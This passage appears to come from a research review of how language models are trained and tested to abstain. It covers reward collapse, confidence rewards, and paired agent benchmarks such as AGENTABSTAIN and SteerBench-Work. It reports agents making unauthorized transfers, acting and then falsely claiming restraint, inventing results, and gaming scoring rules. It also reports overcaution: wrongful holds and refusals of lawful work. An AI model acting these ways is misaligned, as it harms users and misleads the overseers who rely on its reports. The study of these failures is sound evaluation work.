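which is positive whenever p is above 50%. The model trains as if the penalty were 1. With λ = 4.5, the learned threshold moves from 0.82 to 0.5. A question that the model gets right 70% of the time should earn an abstention, since answering loses 0.65 points on average, but training now pushes the model to answer it.

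This applies only when the model answers much less often than once per group. When answers are common, normalization changes how strongly training pushes but leaves the threshold at 0.82. For the 70% question, training therefore lowers the answer rate when it is high and raises it when it is low. The rate settles on the order of 1/G, so the group size, not the penalty, determines how often the model answers such questions.

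The same cancellation may help explain why the search agent refused almost everything. In a group with seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is √7 whether it earns 0.05 or 1, so reducing the reward for refusing doesn't weaken the training signal.

If every response in a group abstains, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. At an answer rate of 0.1%, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight. Some methods discard these groups and sample again. Che and colleagues show that this speeds up the collapse per training step and leaves it unchanged per response generated, because each step requires many more responses. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse.

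### Tests with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

To test the theory on real models, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on trivia questions with a threshold of 0.82. As in the example above, 80% of the training questions were hard for the model and 20% were easy. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would answer. Their training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division couldn't have caused the result.

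They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter version three times. On 500 easy questions that weren't in the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps, and was below 0.002% by step 8,000. But when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

In a comparison run with no rewards on the hard questions and everything else the same, the median stayed at 100%, so the rewards on the hard questions had made the models stop answering the easy ones. In the models that stopped answering, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the anchor's gradient was below 0.0000000002. The comparison run had a reward gradient of 108 at the same point.

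They ran the version with 7 billion parameters only once. It started out more cautious, answering 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to refuse. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. By the end the median was back to 100%, but the average was only 65%, so it still often refused some of the easy questions. The theory allows for such a recovery, but a developer who stopped training after 5,000 steps would have missed it.

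These experiments show that the collapse happens in real models, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. The researchers chose the mix of questions to meet their first condition, and both models belong to one family. They tested the effect of group normalization by calculation and on a four-parameter gate that used signals from a model. They did not test it by training a complete language model.

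### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence, c. Software applies the threshold only after training, when someone uses the model. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means the model gets the best average score by reporting its true probability of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, reporting 70% loses 0.21 points on average, while reporting 100% loses 0.30. The gradient of the average score with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(p − c), where p is the true probability, so it stays large while the report is far from the truth. It has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes cautious, because the model never stops answering.

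The first term rewards right answers, and the method would fail without it. A model that is right 30% of the time would then lose 0.21 points on average if it honestly reported 30% confidence. It would lose no points if it instead gave answers that were certain to be wrong and reported 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with this kind of reward, giving both terms equal weight (α = 1). They prove that a model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. They also show that not every proper scoring rule works. The logarithmic score puts no limit on the penalty for a confident error, so a model can get a higher reward for an answer it knows is wrong than for one that may well be right. With this score, an answer that is 50% likely to be right gets an average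 reward of −0.19 when the model reports 50% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% gets 0.

Che and colleagues want α to be above 1. With α = 1, an honest model that is right with probability p earns p² points on average (leaving out the constant), so raising p from 0 to 5% adds only 0.0025 points. With α = 2, the same increase adds 0.0525 points. The difference matters mostly for questions that a model almost always gets wrong.

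Equal weights worked well in practice. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to 62.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain in ranking right answers above wrong ones was less clear. The calibrated model reported higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 69% of the time. The ordinary model's reported confidence did no better than chance, but the token probabilities of its answers were higher for the right answer 72% of the time. A company that needs only one threshold could therefore use those probabilities without any special training, but it would still need the calibrated reports if its payoffs varied.

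Che and colleagues tested their version with α = 2 on the same mix of questions that had led the other models to stop answering. In the smaller model, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These runs took the confidence from a probe of the model's internal activity, so they don't test whether the model can write an accurate percentage itself, as Damani and colleagues' model did.

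The confidence reward also has to cover the whole range of reported confidence. In a simulation, Che and colleagues removed the training signal for reports below the threshold, since the system would abstain there anyway. The reports then settled just below the threshold, at 0.7499 when the threshold was 0.75.

An and Xu use a simpler confidence report. Their model answers every question and adds "sure" or "unsure", and the system treats "unsure" as an abstention. During training, the model produces ten answers to each question, a second model groups those with the same meaning, and "sure" earns a reward if at least five agree. Correct answers earn a separate reward. This method needs no labels showing which questions the model can answer, but it fixes the threshold for "sure" during training, and a model that repeats the same mistake in most of its answers learns to say "sure".

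### Why other three-way rewards succeed

Che and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and the successes of TruthRL and TIAR. Both methods use a penalty of 1, so nothing changes when group normalization replaces the penalty with 1. The questions used to train TruthRL and TIAR may also be easy enough that answering all of them doesn't lose points on average. A rising average reward in a typical training run doesn't rule out a collapse, because the reward also rises during a collapse.

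The evidence from Wei and colleagues partly fits the point about easy questions. On CRAG with retrieved documents, a Llama model that they fine-tuned to answer everything got 50.7% right, just above the 50% threshold. But without documents such a model got only 28.9% right, and the one trained with the three-way reward still answered 55% of the questions. These results are on test questions, while the condition concerns the training set, but they suggest that a low success rate doesn't always lead a model to stop answering.

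Mohamadi and colleagues ran a harder test, with penalties of up to 20. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. A model trained without a penalty got about 84% right and 16% wrong, so answering every puzzle would lose points on average with any penalty above about 5. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the models learned to abstain on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, and their errors fell below 2%.

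With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. This is close to what the theory predicts, except that the recovery was far quicker than in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Che and colleagues' explanation for TruthRL and TIAR doesn't apply here, because the penalty wasn't 1. The training method didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalties kept their full size.

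The timing of the decision to answer or refuse may matter. The models that stopped answering had to choose in their first token, while the puzzle models reasoned first. A model that has worked through a puzzle has more evidence about whether its solution is right. The puzzle models also got better at the puzzles as they trained. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested models that can refuse at any point in a response.

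Mohamadi and colleagues also compared the three-way reward with trained confidence reports on competition mathematics. The two scored equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the three-way reward scored higher at every penalty above zero, especially large ones. However, it needed a separately trained model for each penalty. A single model trained to follow a penalty stated in the prompt abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose.

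### Train for accuracy, choose the threshold later

A model that can abstain may make few errors because it declines the questions it would get wrong, or because its answers are better to begin with. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by comparing methods that answered the same share of questions. On average across three models and three sets of questions, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. The figure was about the same, 84.6%, when the original model was given no further training and declined questions if its sampled answers differed too much in meaning. TruthRL still made fewer errors, because its training had also improved its answers.

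Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 8.1 percentage points lower than with R-Tuning and 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. The advantage over TruthRL is modest, and the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Its main benefit is that the threshold for withholding answers can still be adjusted after training. When they retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage barely changed, whereas it did change in the runs that Wei and colleagues reported. Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, so the probe had to be fitted again afterwards.

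An adjustable threshold is particularly useful for an agent, because a permanent deletion should require more confidence than a reversible one. An agent trained with one penalty learns only one threshold. If the agent instead names its most likely target and reports its confidence, software can compare that confidence with the threshold for each action. The agent can practise naming targets and reporting confidence on every training case without deleting anything.

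## Testing for both kinds of error

Training can make an agent hold back more often without making it better at choosing when. A test containing only cases where holding back is right can't detect the difference, because an agent that always holds back gets full marks. A mixed test has the same weakness if holding back is right in most of its cases. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test, agents should have paused on 120 of 144 requests, so an agent that always paused would have scored 83%.

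### Pairs that differ in one fact

Equal numbers of both kinds of case aren't enough if the two kinds also differ in superficial ways. If the requests that call for holding back are also longer, an agent could score well by holding back on long requests. Evaluators can remove such clues by writing cases in pairs. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to delete the 2023 staging database. In one version, the logs show no activity for a year, and the agent should delete the database. In the other, the logs show that a test job wrote to it last night, and the agent should check with the engineer. Everything else is the same, so any difference in the agent's behavior must come from the logs or from chance.

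An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. Suppose it ignores the evidence and acts with probability a. It passes the first version with probability a and the second with probability 1 − a, so it passes the pair with probability a(1 − a). This is at most 25%, when a is 50%.

| Agent | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold | All cases | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
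| Always acts | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always holds | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Acts at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Acts at random, 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Right 80% of the time on each version | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The last row assumes that the agent's errors on the two versions are independent. Under that assumption, a paired score of 60% corresponds to being right about 77% of the time, so a paired score looks low even for an agent with decent judgement.

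The first paired tests dealt with harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a test that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark* page describes multi-step agent tasks in harmful and benign versions. The database example is different because the engineer means no harm and the agent has to find the problem itself.

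### Ordinary requests with one thing wrong

Liu and colleagues built AGENTABSTAIN for this situation. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as a file system, an online shop and a travel service. The agent should complete the first task in each pair. The second version changes one thing in the wording, data or tools so that the agent should refuse or ask instead. The eight kinds of change are called triggers. The last column gives the average share of pairs that 17 models passed.

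| Trigger | Acting is right | Holding is right | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The user says which booking's ticket to save | The user doesn't, and several tickets fit | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | Save a draft email | "Finalize" it, which could mean save or send | 39% |
| Contradiction | Find a nonstop flight | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
| High stakes | Copy a file to an archive | Copy it, then delete everything in the folder | 36% |
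| Missing tool | The agent has the eligibility check it needs | It has no such tool | 67% |
| Failed tool | The search tool works | The search tool returns only errors | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Location records agree | Location records clash | 28% |
| Risk found on the way | Records carry no restriction | A tag bars them from ordinary summaries | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired score, 59.5%, and GPT-4o the lowest, 33.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied with Gemini at 59.4%, since each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for acting and 65.4% of those that called for abstaining, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Across all 17 models, the averages were 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for abstaining.

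A model that passed the version of a task where it should act was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the paired version where it should abstain. On 16 of the pairs, at least 16 models completed the task when acting was right, but no more than one abstained correctly when it wasn't.

The models did best with missing tools and worst with conflicting evidence. They did about as well when the problem was visible from the start, as in the first five rows, as when it appeared only during tool use. They did not abstain more reliably when the task would change something. They were right on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of the tasks that required only a report, which fits Ji and colleagues' finding that agents barely respond to possible damage.

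Language models wrote and checked the tasks. Three of the paper's authors each judged 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs well designed, and three outside reviewers approved 92.5% to 95% of another 40. Some labels are debatable. In one task, location records put the user in two places 7 km apart within ten minutes. Liu and colleagues count it as an error to report this without raising a concern, because nobody walks that fast. But a car covers that distance at 42 km/h, and some of the models suggested that the user was in transit. A user who explicitly asks an agent to empty a folder may mean it, and many companies would have a written policy that settles whether the agent should comply.

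### Acting first and claiming restraint afterwards

An agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did. Liu and colleagues therefore graded each run in two ways. A program checked whether the agent had called a commit tool that it should have left alone. GPT-5.4 then read only the final message and judged whether the agent had refused, asked a question or flagged the problem. The two checks give four possible outcomes for tasks where the agent should have held back.

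| What the agent did | What its final message did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | Refused, asked or flagged the problem | 59.9% |
| Held back | Gave no sign of a problem | 17.8% |
| Acted, or delivered the report | Gave no sign of a problem | 19.7% |
| Acted | Refused, asked or flagged the problem | 2.6% |

The paper calls the last outcome post-hoc abstention and describes it as the most dangerous, because the user may believe that nothing has happened. It occurred in 115 runs, 59 of them by OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten of the tasks that could change something. In one task they noted that a required verification tool was missing but still made an unauthorized $500 transfer. A grader who read only the messages would have counted runs like these as successes.

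The agent is telling the truth in some of these runs. The seven models that cancelled a flight before checking the rebooking reported a real problem, but too late.

The second row can also include failures. In one task, the agent had to check what relief supplies were available before requesting them, but it had no tool for checking. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, invented the quantities and reported a submission number that didn't exist. Because it hadn't called the commit tool, the program would count this as holding back.

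These shares allow a rough estimate of how often the agents wrongly changed something. A task that only asks for a report has no commit action to withhold, so the runs in the second row must come from the other half of the tasks, and they make up about 36% of that half. The agents failed 41.5% of the tasks in that half, which leaves only about 6% in which they took the action they should have withheld. The agents averaged 59.1% on abstaining, and most of the failures in the other 41% of runs were therefore wrong reports or silent stops rather than damaging actions.

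In some runs, the agent avoided doing damage only by luck. When a user asked for a $5,000,000 transfer from a personal account, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B all tried to send the money. The transfer failed because the account held $4,825.33.

When agents failed during tool use, they had usually already seen the problem. For the last three triggers in the earlier table, the agent had received the tool result that revealed the problem in 74% of failed runs. GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote the analysis anyway and called it internal. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), another test of agents in risky situations, about half of Llama 3.1 8B's actions were still unsafe when it had recognized a risk in its reasoning.

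### Caution and discernment

Two agents can have the same paired score because one is better at telling cases apart and the other has a more suitable level of caution. Liu and colleagues separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of hold cases where it abstains) − z(share of act cases where it abstains).

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An agent that can't tell the cases apart has a d′ of 0, however cautious it is. GPT-4o scored 0.99 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.06. GPT-5.5 (1.78) and Claude Opus 4.7 (1.73) told the cases apart about equally well, but GPT-5.5 leaned towards acting and Opus was close to neutral.

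A prompt can easily change how cautious an agent is. The researchers added an instruction for the agent to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if it found any of these problems.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 75.1% | 40.1% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% → 87.6% | 43.0% → 67.0% | 36.9% → 58.2% |
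| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% → 56.4% | 79.0% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 51.2% |

The instruction helped the two models that had abstained too rarely. Opus was already cautious, and it became worse overall because it refused far more tasks that it should have completed. Its d′ barely changed. The instruction was written with the eight triggers in mind, so it may help less with other problems. (A single general sentence about asking or declining raised Gemini 3 Flash only to 55.6%.)

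Gemini 3 Flash's 62.9% is also higher than the best score in the main comparison, 59.5%, and Opus reached 64.1% when the researchers ran it with different agent software. The best score in the main comparison therefore depends on the prompts and software as well as the models.

### Risks that the evidence has already resolved

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) found the opposite problem. The models it tested held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have acted, but acted in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Both authors are affiliated with AgentDock and plan to train open models to make fewer wrongful holds, so they have some stake in how serious that error appears.

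Each of the 106 scenarios describes the moment just before an agent acts. The model reads the user's request, the proposed action and the evidence, then allows or blocks the action. Asking a question and handing over both count as blocking. The right answer is to allow the action in 56 scenarios and to block it in 50, so a model that always allowed would score 52.8% and one that always blocked would score 47.2%. The researchers tested 15 models, each with two reasoning settings, for a total of 30 conditions. They ran every scenario five times per condition and used the majority verdict to calculate error rates.

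Many scenarios come from real incidents, including one based on Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used averaged income to claim debts that people often didn't owe. In this scenario, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices, although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 conditions correctly blocked the notices. In the reversed version, an agent is about to send one notice for a confirmed overpayment of 2,840 Australian dollars, and signed checks confirm its legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process. Only 6 of the 30 conditions allowed the notice.

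The models were right on 98.5% of the scenarios built on public incidents and 63.8% of the 13 reversed ones. Larger models weren't necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning had the highest accuracy, 92.8%, and wrongly held back in 14.3% of the cases where it should have acted. With more reasoning, its rate of wrongful holds rose to 30.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 41.1% at its higher reasoning setting. But more reasoning lowered GPT-5.4 nano's rate from 80.4% to 44.6%.

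The Robodebt scenarios aren't a strictly matched pair, because they differ in the number of people and the method as well as in the legal checks. Judging by the published list, only four of the 13 reversed scenarios have a counterpart from the same incident. The 98.5% and 63.8% figures therefore come largely from different incidents, and the gap between them can't show that models are reacting to a resemblance to a famous disaster.

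The labels are also in dispute. The benchmark's owners set them, and the majority of three human raters disagreed on about 12% of the scenarios. With the raters' labels, wrongful holds rise to 41.1% and wrongful acts fall to 0.36%, so the excess of wrongful holds remains. But the gap between the incidents and their reversed versions shrinks from 34.6 points to about 4, so most of the reversed versions' extra difficulty disappears.

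A flaw in the software may have caused some of the wrongful holds. In 17 scenarios, the software added a risk flag because the text contained certain words, such as "score". One of these scenarios was a reversed version of the Apple Card controversy, in which signed fairness checks supported raising a customer's credit limit. The increase was blocked in all 30 conditions. Without the 17 scenarios, wrongful holds fall to 19.4% and wrongful acts rise slightly to 1.25%.

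The prompt may matter even more. Its instruction was to "ask only when the boundary is materially risky", and its examples of risk included external, sensitive and costly actions. A debt notice is external and sensitive no matter how many checks support it, so a model that blocked the notice was arguably following instructions. The researchers didn't test other wordings of the prompt.

### Why the two tests seem to disagree

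Seven models took both tests, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. On average, these seven failed about 17% of the tasks that called for acting in Liu and colleagues' test, including tasks they tried but couldn't finish. In Serdar and Mertayak's test, at the higher reasoning setting, they wrongly held back in about 33% of the cases that called for acting.

The two tests differ greatly in the cases where acting is right. In the first, these are ordinary requests with nothing alarming in them, such as copying a file. In the second, most raise an alarming concern that the evidence already resolves. An agent could easily copy the file in the first test and still refuse to send a lawful debt notice in the second.

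The tests also differ in the cases where holding back is right. In the first, the agent is working on a task and has to notice that a detail is missing or that two records conflict. In the second, the model only has to judge an action, and it is given the evidence and prompted to look for risk. Many of the dangers in the second test are also famous, so a model may know from its training what happened.

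The two tests are closer on wrongful acts than on their headline figures of 41% and 1%. Many of the failures to abstain in the first test were silent stops or wrong reports, so the comparison for wrongful acts is between roughly 6% and 1%. Using the majority verdict from five runs also lowers the second figure. If a model wrongly allowed an action in 10% of its runs, it would do so in at least three runs out of five less than 1% of the time.

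The first test can measure whether an agent notices problems while it works, but not whether it will accept good evidence that a worrying action is safe. The second test measures that, but its scenarios are single-turn descriptions, so a model never has to find the evidence, use a tool or respond after someone rejects its action. The first test is also single-turn, so the task ends when the agent asks a question, and the test can't show what the agent would do with the answer.

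### Results on newer models

Both tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including the later GPT-5.6 family. Its 35 scenarios average about 15 turns, and in many of them a simulated user adapts its requests to try to get the agent to break a rule. It also includes matched versions in which the rules permit the action. An unsafe completion here is a wrongful act under such pressure, and an over-refusal is a wrongful hold.

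| Model | Unsafe completions | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

Models that make fewer of one error mostly make fewer of the other, so the better models are better at telling the cases apart, not just more cautious, at least when a user is pressuring them. The researchers call these results preliminary. Llama 3.3 70B ranks among the best, which suggests that the ranking reflects how models handle this kind of pressure as well as their general judgement. The GPT-5.6 results don't show how the same models would handle missing details or risks that signed evidence has cleared. Still, scores on HiL-Bench rose sharply within months, so the 59.5% and 28.1% figures may already be out of date for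 the newest models.

### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to test an agent before it gets access to real systems could proceed as follows.

1. Write every case in two versions that differ in one fact. Some pairs should remove or contradict a detail that the agent needs. Others should show an alarming sign in both versions and evidence that resolves it in only one. People who didn't write the cases should label them without seeing the intended answers, and the evaluator should report disputed pairs separately.

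2. Log every attempted tool call, whether it succeeded, what changed and what the agent told the user. Attempts matter because an empty account can stop a transfer that the agent should never have tried. The number of changes matters because an agent can break fewer rules by doing less. *NOMOS* (2026), which tests software that blocks calls forbidden by a written policy, reports both. In its simulated retail tasks, violations fell from 188 to 40 while the agent still made about 1.3 changes per run.

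3. Weight each error by its own consequences. Serdar and Mertayak give errors a weight of 1, 2 or 4 depending on how hard the proposed action is to undo, and they apply it to both kinds of error. But wrongly holding back on a permanent deletion is usually easy to put right. Irreversibility should raise the weight of a wrongful act, while a wrongful hold should count for whatever the delay does.

4. Adjust for how often each kind of case occurs, since a paired test makes them equally common. Suppose acting is right for 950 of a company's 1,000 requests. At rates of 28.1% and 1.0%, the agent would make about 267 wrongful holds and half a wrongful act. If a wrongful hold loses 1 point and a wrongful act loses 19, the holds do far more damage in total.

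5. Run each version about five times and count every run, because a deployed agent acts once and doesn't take a vote. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, a fifth of the pairs changed outcome, although the overall score moved by only 2.5 points. Repeats don't replace new cases, though. Showing with 95% confidence that wrongful acts are below 1% takes 299 independent cases without an error.

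6. Report wrongful acts, wrongful holds and the paired score together, with margins of error and the scores for always acting and always holding. Give silent stops and false claims of restraint their own rates. A refusal rate can't stand in for these, since *AURA-Eval* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about equally often but weren't equally safe. Task success needs a companion figure for success without a violation. In *NOMOS*, 52 of the 239 retail tasks that an unprotected agent passed included a violation. Success can also come from doing nothing, as in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), where the model solution to 24 of 50 tasks changes nothing.

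## Whether learned restraint carries over to new situations

A paired test can confirm that training an agent to hold back has improved its judgement. But in deployment, the agent will meet cases unlike any in the training data or the test. For example, an agent that learned to stop when two databases fit an engineer's description may or may not stop when two customers share a name.

### Three kinds of transfer

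Restraint can carry over in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| What is new | What the agent learned | The new case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Stop when two databases fit the request | Two customers share the name on a refund |
| Reason for doubt | Stop when two databases fit the request | One database fits, but two logs disagree about whether anyone uses it |
| Acting instead of answering | Reply "I don't know which one you mean" to a question | Leave the delete command alone when told to delete |

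A good test of whether restraint carries over changes only one factor at a time. To test a new subject, the evaluator keeps the reason for doubt and the format the same. To test whether restraint carries over from answers to actions, the evaluator presents the same doubt once as a question and once as a task with working tools, and logs the tool calls.

Each test also needs to measure how often the agent acts on unclear requests and how often it holds back on clear ones, both before and after training. Suppose training makes an agent hold back on 60% of unclear requests, up from 40%. If it also holds back on 22% of clear requests, up from 10%, then d′ stays at about 1.03, so the agent has become more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

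### Training on questions about time

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about who or what held some position at a given time. Each question comes with a document, and some have no right answer, such as who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. The researchers then tested the models on three question sets unrelated to dates: HellaSwag (everyday common sense), MMLU (exam questions) and SQuAD (questions about a passage).

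In each cell below, the first number is how many unanswerable questions the model rightly abstained on, and the second is how many answerable ones it wrongly abstained on. HellaSwag and MMLU each had about 240 unanswerable questions, and SQuAD had 1,531.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 7 / 44 | 17 / 60 | 193 / 19 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 33 / 134 | 42 / 92 | 1,062 / 330 |
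| 1.5B, before training | 36 / 267 | 18 / 103 | 1,266 / 1,047 |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned | 43 / 161 | 28 / 133 | 1,052 / 665 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 11 / 4 |

Fine-tuning gave mixed results. On HellaSwag, the larger model gained 26 correct abstentions and 90 wrong ones, which looks like general caution. It did much better on SQuAD, gaining 869 correct abstentions and 311 wrong ones. SQuAD is the set most like TimeQA, since both require the model to notice that a passage doesn't contain the answer. The smaller model made more correct abstentions and fewer wrong ones on HellaSwag, but fewer of both on SQuAD.

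Reinforcement learning almost stopped a small model from abstaining on questions outside the subject it was trained on. On the easier half of TimeQA, the model recognised unanswerable questions better after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, but on SQuAD it abstained on only 11 of 1,531 questions.

The reward may explain much of this. A right answer earned up to 2 points, a right abstention earned 1, and everything else earned 0 (ignoring a small bonus for format). A model that always finds the answer when there is one should therefore abstain only if the chance that the question is unanswerable is above two thirds. Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, so answering nearly always had the higher expected reward. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model abstained on everything, much like the collapse during training described earlier. These results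 are evidence against this training recipe more than against reinforcement learning in general.

### Better reasoning without better restraint

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that a model can get worse at noticing when a question in a subject has no answer, even as it gets better at the subject. They assembled 20 sets of questions covering six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the facts may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

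Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from, on questions that called for abstaining. They abstained less often even in mathematics and science, where their training had made them more accurate. Some of these questions were word problems with necessary facts removed, and the models often invented the missing facts. They expressed more doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

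Training also affected abstention differently across the six reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on human preferences raised abstention for most reasons, but lowered it when the context lacked a detail. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few such cases. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, lowered abstention. A model can therefore improve at abstaining for one reason and get worse for another, and an average over all six doesn't show this.

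These results show that skill doesn't automatically bring restraint, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that acting and abstaining are nearly independent in agents. The results don't show that training for restraint fails to transfer, because none of these models had such training.

Newer evidence on reasoning is more mixed. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features added after March 2025, which the documents available to the models didn't cover. The researchers could switch extended reasoning on and off in 13 of the models.

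Without documents, switching it on lowered the rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. In many of the cases where models stopped abstaining, they flatly denied that the new item existed. With five retrieved passages, the average hardly changed, because abstention rose by 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 in the other seven. Newer and larger models were no better at abstaining when they lacked the answer.

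### A small gain on unfamiliar questions

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) provide the best evidence for transfer in *Abstain-R1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 examples from many subjects, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model received 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. They tested the model on questions from the same sources as the training examples and on two sets that were new to it.

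| Test | | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | Abstained when it should | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| | Abstained when it shouldn't | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA (new) | Abstained when it should | 30.0% | 40.1% |
| | Abstained when it shouldn't | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| SelfAware (new) | Abstained when it should | 82.3% | 91.4% |

On Abstain-QA, right abstentions rose by 10 points and wrong ones by only 1.5, so d′ rose from 0.50 to 0.71. This is a real but small improvement in judgement on unfamiliar questions. On familiar sources, d′ rose by about 1.7, eight times as much. Liang and colleagues report only refusals on SelfAware, so that result can't show whether judgement improved there.

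Prompting alone can also produce part of the large gain on familiar sources. With five worked examples in its prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the untrained model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and 23.2% of the answerable ones.

Thakur and colleagues tested the same model on their *Minecraft* questions, along with two models that another project, Trust-Align, trained to answer only from retrieved documents. The d′ column is calculated from the other two columns. The attempt rates marked "about" are a model's accuracy on all answerable questions divided by its accuracy on those it attempted.

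| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 1.8 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 1.1 |

All three trained models had high abstention rates, but the Trust-Align models attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions, and the smaller one's accuracy over all answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that this training shifts the balance between attempting and declining without improving the trade-off itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special training in abstention, matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% abstention rate while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions.

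That conclusion compares the trained models with the best of 40 other combinations of model and setting, most of which use models much larger than 3 billion parameters. A model could improve a good deal on its own past performance without beating the best of them, and Abstain-R1 seems to have done so. Its abstention rose by 52 points, 40 of which came from the prompt. With the prompt held constant, training added 12 points of correct abstention and reduced attempts by under 3 points. This is again a modest gain in judgement, and it fits the Abstain-QA result.

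The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because its models learned to decline whenever the documents don't contain the answer, while answers from memory also count in this test. But a company that deploys a model in a new setting will create this kind of mismatch too.

### What the model may have learned

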